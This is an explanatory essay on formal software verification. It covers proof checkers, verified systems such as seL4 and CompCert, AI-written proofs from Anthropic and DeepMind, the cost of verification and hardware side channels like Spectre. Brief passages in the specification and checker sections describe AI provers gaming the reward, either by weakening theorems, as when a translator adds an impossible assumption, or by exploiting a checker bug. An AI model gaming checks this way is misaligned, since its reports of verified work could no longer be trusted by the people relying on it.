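The proof is a chain of steps that leads from the precondition and the model to the postcondition. Experts can take years to find a proof, but checking it is mechanical. Computers have checked proofs since Automath, a 1967 system that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) places at the start of the field. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Well-designed checkers keep those rules in a small core, and only the core can accept a statement as a theorem. A bug elsewhere in the tool may stop a user from completing a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

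Because the checker verifies the proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks this makes proofs an ideal task for AI language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker does not test whether the specification and the model of the machine are correct, so it will accept a valid proof even if the statement proved is useless.

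### A worked example

Suppose a program receives a message and a number *n*, the message's stated length. It has set aside a buffer, a region of memory, with room for 16 bytes. In the programming language C, the code might be:

```
if (n <= 16)
    memcpy(buffer, source, n);
```

The second line copies *n* bytes from the source into the buffer. If the program writes past the end of the buffer, it overwrites whatever is next to the buffer in memory. Attackers have used such overflows for decades to take control of computers.

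**Precondition.** The buffer has 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15. The source has at least 16 readable bytes and does not overlap the buffer.

The **postcondition** is that the program has changed nothing outside the buffer and that, if *n* is between 0 and 16, the first *n* bytes of the buffer match the first *n* bytes of the source.

In the model, *n* is an ordinary integer. The program starts a counter *i* at 0. While *i* < *n*, it copies byte *i* and adds 1 to *i*.

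**Proof.** If *n* is greater than 16, the check fails and the program writes nothing, so the postcondition holds. If *n* is at most 16, consider this statement: the bytes before position *i* match the source, and nothing outside the buffer has changed. It is true at the start, when *i* is 0 and the program has copied nothing. Suppose it is true at some later point and the copying continues. Then 0 ≤ *i* < *n* ≤ 16, so *i* is at most 15 and the next write lands inside the buffer. The statement is therefore still true after *i* goes up by 1. By induction it is true when the copying stops. For *n* of 0 or more, the copying stops when *i* reaches *n*, which gives the second half of the postcondition. For negative *n* it stops at once, before the program has written anything. ∎

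The program has a serious vulnerability, even though the argument is valid and covers every integer. A careful tester who tried 0, 16 and 17, the values where mistakes are most likely, would also find nothing wrong.

In C, *n* is normally a signed number, so it can be negative. The copying function takes its length as an unsigned number, which is always zero or more. The check compares signed numbers, so an *n* of −1 passes because it is less than 16. On a 64-bit machine, the copying function then receives −1 as 2^64 − 1, or about 18 billion billion. The program writes past the end of the buffer and, at best, crashes.

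The error is in the model, where the number in the check and the number of bytes copied are the same. In an accurate model, the number of bytes copied is *n* when *n* is 0 or more, and 2^64 + *n* when *n* is negative. The proof must then also show that the number of bytes copied is at most 16 whenever *n* is at most 16. That is false for *n* = −1, so the checker would reject any attempt to prove it, and the failed attempt would lead the programmer to the bug.

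The programmer can make the theorem provable in two ways. One is to change the check to require that *n* is between 0 and 16. The other is to leave the code alone and add "*n* is not negative" to the precondition. This second change makes whoever supplies *n* responsible for safety, and if *n* arrives over the internet, that person may be the attacker. A reader who checks only the specification's postcondition would miss this.

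Such mismatches are easy to introduce. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python. All three gave the obvious translation, which changes the function's meaning because Python's integers can grow without limit, whereas C's have a maximum. The C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer exceeds that maximum.

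### The record of verified systems

seL4 is a small operating-system core that isolates programs from one another, so that a hacked program cannot interfere with the rest. In 2009, after years of expert work, its developers completed a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C. The main theorem is functional correctness, which means that the code behaves exactly as its specification describes. This rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors. For some processors, further proofs extend this guarantee from the C code to the machine code, so users need not trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot alter another program's data, obstruct its access to resources or learn its secrets without authorisation.

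Which of these guarantees a user gets depends on the processor and the configuration. Proofcraft (2026), the company that extends the proofs, completed the proof about secrets for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. In June it finished proving functional correctness for a version meant for cars and similar machines, which mix critical and less critical tasks, but so far only on RISC-V, a less common family of processors. Until a change in June 2026, users who wanted the guarantee about secrets also had to fix in advance how much running time each group of programs would get for the whole life of the system.

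seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers have not proved. On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. The hardware has to work as the model predicts. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards and disks do, must be absent or well behaved, which in practice means verifying their drivers too. The proof about secrets covers what programs can read in the kernel's memory, but not what they can infer from timing.

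According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. During that time, its developers have found small defects in every class of code or assumption that the proof leaves out, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They have also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. This comparison is stronger evidence of the proof's value than the absence of defects alone, because a capable team wrote both the verified and unverified code and found defects only in the unverified code.

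Outsiders obtained a similar result for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the others' was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

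CompCert had such bugs too. Six were in its front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not then cover. One of these made CompCert get a comparison involving −1 wrong, through the same confusion of signed and unsigned numbers as in the buffer example. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. A later tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Csmith tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. This was the only compiler for which Csmith found none.

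The testers used the same method on verified and unverified compilers, so their results are among the best evidence that proof removes bugs that skilled programmers otherwise leave behind. However, Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or several other common features of C, so the results are little evidence of how well the compilers handle those features.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme first gave a "red team" of professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles, their documents and their source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over flying the aircraft. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000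 lines of what they called high-assurance code, much of it in a new language that guarantees memory safety. They proved that the whole system was memory-safe, would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on every proper message it received.

Sixteen months into the programme, the red team spent another six weeks trying to break in, again with the full source code, and failed. The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access, and the theorem about messages does not cover jamming, which stops them from arriving. The trial also cannot separate the effect of proof from that of better engineering, because the original quadcopter had almost no security and the rebuilt one had a new operating system, a new processor and a requirement for credentials. Still, the attackers knew everything about the design except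 the keys, as Kerckhoffs told designers to expect, and the researchers later published the code under an open-source licence.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which lets several computers maintain shared data even if some of them fail. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. When the abstract circulated on a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, replied that the abstract could mislead on its own, and quoted the paper's account of where the bugs were. The bugs were in the specifications, in the verification tools, and in the thin layer of code that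 connects each verified program to the operating system. The search lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

### Errors in the specification

Verified code has a good record of matching its specification, so an attacker does better to look for errors or omissions in the specification. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the work of Fonseca and colleagues, gives the example of a specification that doesn't require the system to carry out each request at most once. Without that requirement, a program could make the same bank transfer twice and still meet its specification.

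A dispute over libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, shows how errors in a specification can persist. On 12 February 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described three. The two companies were already in open conflict over earlier bug reports, but Symbolic Software's post quotes the relevant code, so readers can check the technical claims.

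Two of the errors were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way of agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers and later expands them, rounding each time to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor before dividing. The specification added the right amount for compression but copied that amount into the formula for expansion, which has a different divisor. As a result, 0 could expand to 832 instead of 0. The program did the calculation correctly.

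Nobody could have proved that this correct program matched the wrong specification, so a completed attempt would have exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, nobody had completed an attempt. The build system accepted the relevant modules without checking them, although Cryspen's documentation marked them as fully verified. The missing checks also hid the third error, a supporting theorem stating that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that ran the proofs for the slower modules.

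*Verification Theatre*, a longer study by Kobeissi (2026), who works at Symbolic Software, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in the specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's own account of an older library, HACL*, describes a similar pattern. The library's 135,000 lines of C and assembly come from verified source, with about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years the project twice found errors in its specifications, but users more commonly reported bugs in the connecting code.

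AI can write specifications too, but *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) warns that an agent rewarded for completing a proof may find it easier to weaken the statement than to fix the program. The paper gives an example from a test of systems that translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The testers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. When one system translated the step, it added the assumption that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

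Models of the program can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model mechanically, so that fixing one translation rule corrects every program that depends on it. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and look for differences. This check has the usual limits of testing, but they apply only to the link between model and program.

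### Failures around the proof

A correct proof of the right property still depends on the trusted computing base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI tester would not know the code was verified, then had it attack the program for a night. In more than 105 million runs, the AI found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

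One fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is for 2^64 − 1 bytes, the total exceeds the largest number the machine can hold and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a vast amount of data into them. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger this error, which closely resembles the one in the buffer example. The other fault was in the code that reads a ZIP file's header, for which nobody had written any theorems. A file whose header listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory and crash.

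One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Users want this from a compression program, but the theorem alone doesn't cover files that the program did not make, which are the kind an attacker would send. A program that returned its data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

One way to shrink the trusted computing base is to prove properties of the compiled machine code, so that the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. One model of the processor then works for programs in any language. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes work by the security firm Zellic that takes this approach. Keles welcomes the approach but thinks it solves a small part of the problem, because users still have to trust the models of the processor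 and the operating system.

Side channels remain even when everything in the model is right. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) explains how one program can spy on another without reading its memory. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store that programs share. When one program uses its memory, it changes what is in the cache, and another program can detect this because some of its own memory accesses become slower. Verification of a defence for seL4 was still under way in June 2026. Cryptographers try to avoid such leaks by writing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is. Bhargavan notes that compilers can undo this, and that Cryspen does not prove the compiled version of libcrux free of such leaks.

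The checker could also be wrong. seL4's developers consider this much less likely than a false assumption, and Kleppmann thinks it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker. Keles reports that, since AI began writing proofs in bulk, people discussing a new Lean proof have started to consider whether the AI might have exploited a bug in Lean's core. The worry is reasonable, because an AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof would also be rewarded for exploiting such a bug, and it can make far more attempts than a person. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would give the same kind of protection as Wheeler's use of a second compiler.

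### What a claim of "verified" should disclose

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties that someone has proved about a particular program. When verification was rare and laborious, readers could assume that experts had chosen worthwhile properties and that other experts had reviewed them. Neither assumption is safe when AI can produce proofs in large numbers. A useful claim would tell readers:

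- **What property the proof establishes.** A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The claim should include the preconditions, and identify who has to make sure that they hold.
- **Which program it covers.** This means the version, the configuration, the processor, and whether the proof concerns source code or machine code. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), for instance, the researchers specify that one of their proofs covers a library's portable code but not its faster versions for particular processors.
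- **What it assumes.** seL4's list is a good model, because it separates assumptions that are merely unproved from those known to be false, such as the assumption that the model captures every way in which information can leak.
- **Whether the checker has run on the current version.** Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in libcrux, but Amazon managed them better by documenting the limits of its proofs and running them automatically. If the code and proofs are open, outsiders can run the checker as well.
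- **How anyone has tested the specification and the model.** The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every change. Some test verified code, to find out whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

A recent claim comes close to this standard. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries, and establish that for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which run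 different machine code compiled from the same source, so that code would need a separate proof.

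## How much has AI lowered the cost of such proofs?

Until recently, experts had to write security proofs largely by hand, so only a few small programs had them. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4's proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C. astrangeattractor reports that seL4's developers thought they could do the same job again in 8 person-years, and that CompCert's proof took 6.

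An organisation that badly needs a secure kernel can pay for 20 person-years of work. The larger obstacle is that the cost of a proof seems to rise much faster than the length of the program.

### Why long programs cost so much more

astrangeattractor combines three findings about proofs that people wrote. Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. In seL4's components, the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code. Together these imply that a program twice as long takes about four times the effort. If a reference project of *L* lines took *P* person-years, and AI makes the work *S* times faster, a new project of *n* lines needs:

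effort = P × (n/L)² / S

The reference is seL4, rounded up to 10,000 lines, so *P* is 20 person-years. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so its proof takes 20 × 10² = 2,000 person-years without AI. A tenfold speed-up reduces this to 200 person-years, or five years for a team of 40. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as the reference.

| Length of program | Person-years without AI | With a 10-fold speed-up | With a 100-fold speed-up |
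|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 lines | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million lines | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million lines (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Under the formula, the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length, so a hundredfold speed-up only lets the same labour verify a program ten times as long. A 2008 estimate put the work of writing the Linux kernel at 7,500 person-years. Verifying today's kernel with the same labour would take a speed-up of about 43,000 times.

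These numbers are very rough. The values of *P* and *L* come from a single project, as astrangeattractor acknowledges, and the estimate leaves out the work of writing the specification. The quadratic growth may also be avoidable. One plausible reason for it is that the prover has to show that every operation in a program preserves every rule the program relies on, so doubling both the operations and the rules quadruples the work. If that is right, the growth is quadratic only within parts of a program that can interfere with one another. Ten well-separated parts of 10,000 lines would take 20 person-years each, or 200 in total instead of 2,000, plus the work of proving that they are separate. This would help little with Linux, because almost any part of the kernel can write to memory that another part uses.

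Results from mathematics competitions suggested that *S*, the speed-up from AI, might be about 100, but competition problems are clean and well defined. In ordinary programming, people using AI were 56 per cent faster in one experiment and 19 per cent slower in another. astrangeattractor concluded that a speed-up of 3 to 10 over the next few years was most plausible without a major push, though two laboratories have since made something like one. astrangeattractor also advised funders to choose projects well under 500,000 lines.

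### Early tests

In 2025 the standard measure of AI's skill at this work was the vericoding benchmark, a collection of more than 12,000 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 per cent of those in Lean. In a later test on 423 of the Lean problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent when it was allowed 50 calls and could search Lean's mathematical library. The two tests used different problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but little room for improvement remains on the benchmark.

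It also measured only part of the job. Galois, a formal methods company, described the rest in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Its researcher had tried AI models designed to prove individual Lean theorems, but proving them was a small part of how he used Lean. He also had to work out which concepts and theorems a theory needed, express them in Lean, break large theorems into manageable ones and find out why Lean had rejected something. Any proof that people keep using will also need repairs eventually.

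In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would transform the economics of verification. He also expected AI to increase demand for verification, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Within a year, AI agents were doing most of the tasks on Galois's list for programs that people actually use.

### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic produced its proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, working with Theorem, a verification start-up. The two companies reused existing tests instead of writing a new specification for every library.

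The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs until something goes wrong. Each library has at least one harness, a short piece of code that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library's functions. *Pre-QED* (2026), a follow-up study, describes how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

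1. The system compiles the library and its harness into a single RISC-V program that contains all the supporting code it needs.
2. It generates a specification from the harness: the program must finish without failing on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's small core checks it.

A fuzzer can only sample these inputs, whose number has more than 150 million digits.

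When a library has a bug that the harness can reach, the failed proof can lead the agent to it, as in the buffer example. The project found hundreds of bugs this way, and Claude wrote patches for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML data, according to the Russian technology news site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). *Pre-QED* mentions defects that appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Fuzzers rarely find these because they rely on running a program as often as possible, and long inputs slow them down.

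These libraries had already been tested with OSS-Fuzz, so the bugs are good evidence that proof finds errors that heavy testing misses. Not all of them were serious vulnerabilities, however. A failed internal check may stop a program without giving an attacker any control over it.

The choice of theorem explains much of the low cost, because one can state that a library should not crash without knowing what the library is for. The project also attempted some stronger properties. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard for the format. That proof is closer to what seL4's developers did than a proof that a program never crashes. For comparison, astrangeattractor listed zlib as a candidate for verification, at 55,000 lines. By the quadratic formula, a full proof of a program that size would take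 about 60 person-years even with a tenfold speed-up. The kernel carries its own smaller version, so the comparison overstates the AI's achievement.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

A harness uses a library in one particular way, and the theorem covers only that use. *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof can hold while the library remains buggy. For example, if a harness always opens a file, reads it and closes it, the theorem doesn't cover an application that tries to read the file after closing it, or one that turns on an option the harness never uses. *Pre-QED* therefore proposes "verification harnesses", which model every legal way of using a library, and has published them for 29 libraries as open challenges. Theorems based on these harnesses are harder to prove because they have to cover every permitted sequence of calls as well as every input.

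The model of the computer is narrow in other ways besides its choice of processor. Each program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic also acknowledged, in a passage Leip quotes, that most people load the C library (the standard code that C programs share) separately when the program starts. The compiled program in the proof instead has a simpler C library built in.

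EconoTimes reports that Anthropic was publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes to their code, the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components. Outsiders can therefore rerun the checker on code that Claude found to be sound, but not on the libraries it repaired. Because Claude failed to prove some targets, a fair estimate of the cost per theorem would include those failures as well as the 239 successes.

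### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

The project produced about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as seL4's, though Keles puts the total at a billion. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. seL4's experts wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year, so 180 million lines would have taken them 18,000 person-years, but this comparison does not measure the speed-up.

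The proof for cJSON, a small library that reads a common text format for data, shows why. It has roughly 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, a ratio of about 1,600 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for seL4. On these numbers alone, the AI looks 70 times less efficient than people. But the ratios measure different things:

- The cJSON proof is about machine code, in which one line of C can become many instructions. The main seL4 proof is about the C code itself.
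- The compiled program includes the harness and parts of the C library, so the proof has to deal with far more than the 391 lines.
- seL4's main theorem is functional correctness. The cJSON theorem establishes only that the program finishes without failing, which is a much weaker property and should need less proof per line.
- People who write proofs by hand keep them short, because they have to read and repair them. An AI agent has little reason to look for an elegant argument if the checker accepts a tedious one.
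- seL4's developers designed the kernel with the proof in mind. cJSON's author did not.

The length of a proof matters less than it used to, since nobody has to read it. Leip argues that human attention now goes to the parts people still have to trust. People can examine the checker and the model of the machine once, then use them for many proofs. Each program still needs its own statements of what is being proved, but these are much shorter than the proofs.

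### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind used AI to prove much stronger properties of a single program. Earlier proofs covered the design of the Signal protocol, the encryption method of the messaging app Signal, but programmers can make mistakes when they implement a sound design. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, down to the machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, the type in most phones. They describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

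The system, AlphaProof Code, uses an AI agent to draft specifications in Lean under human guidance. A mathematical model describes what each Arm instruction does. A team of prover agents then writes proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's core has checked it against the specification that people approved, so an agent cannot succeed by weakening the theorem, the failure that Tolmach and Klaus warned about.

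The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake, in which two devices agree on their first secret key by a method meant to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker who watches the handshake does not learn the key.
- **Authentication:** the other party in the conversation is who they appear to be.
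- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the devices have exchanged fresh keys.

Cryptographers have two main ways of stating such properties, and the paper uses both. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption cannot be broken without the right key, and are used to look for flaws in how the protocol uses it. Computational proofs are more realistic. They model the attacker as a program with limited computing power and bound its chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

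The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of Arm instructions. (DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), by Kohli and Chaudhuri, says "over three million", which is another reason not to rely on line counts.) That is 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, so nearly all of the text is checked by software rather than by people. Still, 26,000 lines is three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the result. This approach saves human effort only if those lines are easier to review than libsignal itself, or if other projects reuse them. The description of Arm instructions should be reusable, because it isn't specific to Signal.

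The process took four weeks, according to a German news report (Schock, 2026). DeepMind said comparable work had previously taken expert teams years. Human experts decided what to prove, people had to review only about 1 per cent of the code base, and Signal's staff commented on the method. If the 1 per cent refers to all the Lean code, people still had about 65,000 lines to review, which is a lot for four weeks.

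The four weeks measure elapsed time, though, not labour cost. The paper has nine authors, and one of them, Tej Chajed, had spent years building verified storage systems. So had Nickolai Zeldovich, who wrote the Anthropic study with 14 co-authors. Both projects show what specialists can do with powerful AI, but they don't show that the volunteers who maintain a typical open-source library could do the same with the same models.

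DeepMind also tested whether its specification could catch real mistakes. The researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, Schock reports, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The test is useful because a specification that the faulty versions satisfied would have been too weak. But it used only two bugs, both known to the researchers in advance. A stronger test would use bugs that someone else had chosen and hidden.

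EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs concern a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. They cover neither the whole of libsignal nor the app, and they exclude group conversations and the rest of the phone. An attacker who takes over the phone's operating system can read messages on the screen without breaking any encryption.

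### Proofs for ordinary computers

Zellic's project addresses one of the main gaps in the Anthropic study, the choice of processor. The project began in mid-September 2026. By the end of October, Zellic and its partner V12 had published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use.

Leip's account shows how much harder this is than the same task on RISC-V. Before an ordinary C program's own code starts, the start-up code in glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library in the Anthropic study. One function in that code compares two pieces of text. Its simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the version glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because its programmers optimised it for speed.

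The result is still a research preview. The proof assumes one specific processor, a single thread and an operating system on which memory requests never fail. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as every run that gets past start-up ends as specified. Zellic has shown that these methods can work on programs for x86, the most common type of processor in desktops and servers, but hasn't yet shown that it can verify many such programs cheaply.

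Keles names Harmonic among the other companies working on similar problems. Harmonic, a start-up known for AI that proves mathematical theorems, now also verifies C programs and hardware designs.

### What limits progress now

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of what to assume. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. This is an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish that the software is correct, because nobody had defined "correct".

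The two large projects of 2026 both had unusually easy access to specifications. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from existing tests, and DeepMind could draw on decades of work by cryptographers on defining secrecy and authentication. Most software has no comparable source. A web browser has to handle millions of badly written pages acceptably to users, and no document defines how it should handle all of them. The people who knew what an old business program was supposed to do may have retired. AI can suggest a specification by reading the code, but that specification may include the code's mistakes.

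Some software also lacks a usable mathematical model. Many banks and government departments still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that exists in many incompatible versions. astrangeattractor found that researchers in the 1990s had formalised only about 40 per cent of the language. All three new projects avoided this problem by working from machine code. A proof about machine code does not directly cover the source code, so programmers may struggle to trace a failed proof to the line they need to change.

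Concurrency, in which several sequences of instructions (threads) run at the same time and share memory, is a more basic difficulty. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and a bug may appear in just one of them. Experts deal with this by finding rules that hold whatever the order, but astrangeattractor notes that for some concurrent systems they still lack a good framework for stating the properties they want. This is why the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. The Anthropic and Zellic proofs both assume a single thread, whereas operating systems, browsers and most servers use many. More computing power will help find proofs in existing frameworks, but a person or an AI system has to invent the missing ones.

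Proofs also need upkeep. A new feature can invalidate an old proof or require a new specification. Proofs about machine code are especially fragile, because a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source code stays the same. For a human team, this could mean months of work after every release. AI agents can repair proofs too, and reducing the work of repair may matter more in the long run than reducing the work of the first proof, since people keep changing the programs they use. Neither of the large studies tested repair, because each covered fixed versions of its programs over a few weeks. A good test would be to keep the proofs for one actively developed library up to date for a year and count the hours its maintainers spend on them.

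Computing power is replacing much of the labour. Agents solve more problems when they can make more attempts, so the price of a proof increasingly depends on how much computing someone buys. That changes the meaning of *S* in the quadratic formula. If thousands of agents can work in parallel, a proof that would have taken 2,000 person-years may take a few weeks, but somebody still has to pay for them all. If the total work still grows with the square of the program's length, a program ten times as long will cost a hundred times as much to verify. Neither project has tested whether it does, because the Anthropic study covered many separate programs, so its total cost grew with the number of programs, and DeepMind verified only a small part of one. Someone would have to verify a single, tightly connected program of several hundred thousand lines to find out whether AI has changed the shape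 of the cost curve or only lowered it.

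## Can the hardware underneath be checked as well?

The proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries protect people only if the real processor behaves like its mathematical model. Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* that encryption, for example, is useless if the chip lets other programs read the memory that holds the keys. They add that hardware flaws are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to patch.

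A chip's design may be flawed, or the chip inside a machine may differ from its design. A mathematical proof can help check the design, but only physical evidence can show that a particular chip matches it.

### Correct results, leaked secrets

Spectre, a family of attacks made public in January 2018, showed that a chip can carry out every instruction correctly and still leak secrets. Processors are much faster than memory, so a value may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. In the meantime, a fast processor guesses which way the program will go and carries on, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results.

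Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) found in *Spectre Attacks* that this clean-up is incomplete. Suppose a program correctly checks that each request stays within bounds. An attacker sends it many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then sends one that is out of bounds. Acting on that prediction, the processor reads a secret byte and uses it to choose which piece of memory to fetch next. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the fetched piece of memory stays in the cache. The attacker can then work out the byte by timing how quickly each piece loads.

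A proof that the program is correct would still hold during the attack, because the forbidden read never becomes part of the program's official results. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm designs used in phones. One version, written in JavaScript, read data from the browser that was running it. The researchers concluded that a sound solution would require new processor designs and an agreed statement of what a chip may leak.

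More than eight years later, the defences still have gaps. One common defence wipes the processor's record of past guesses before sensitive code uses it. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* describes how two researchers, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan, got other code to run after the wipe but before the sensitive code used the record. On an AMD machine with a current version of Linux, they read protected memory at about five bytes a second. In half their attempts, they copied the file that stores the administrator's password in scrambled form. AMD released a patch. Intel says in *TONTOU* (2026) that its existing guidance covers the problem and that it has seen no complete attack on its processors in the real world. Blocking all interruptions between the wipe and the sensitive code would be a more thorough fix, but it would probably slow computers too much.

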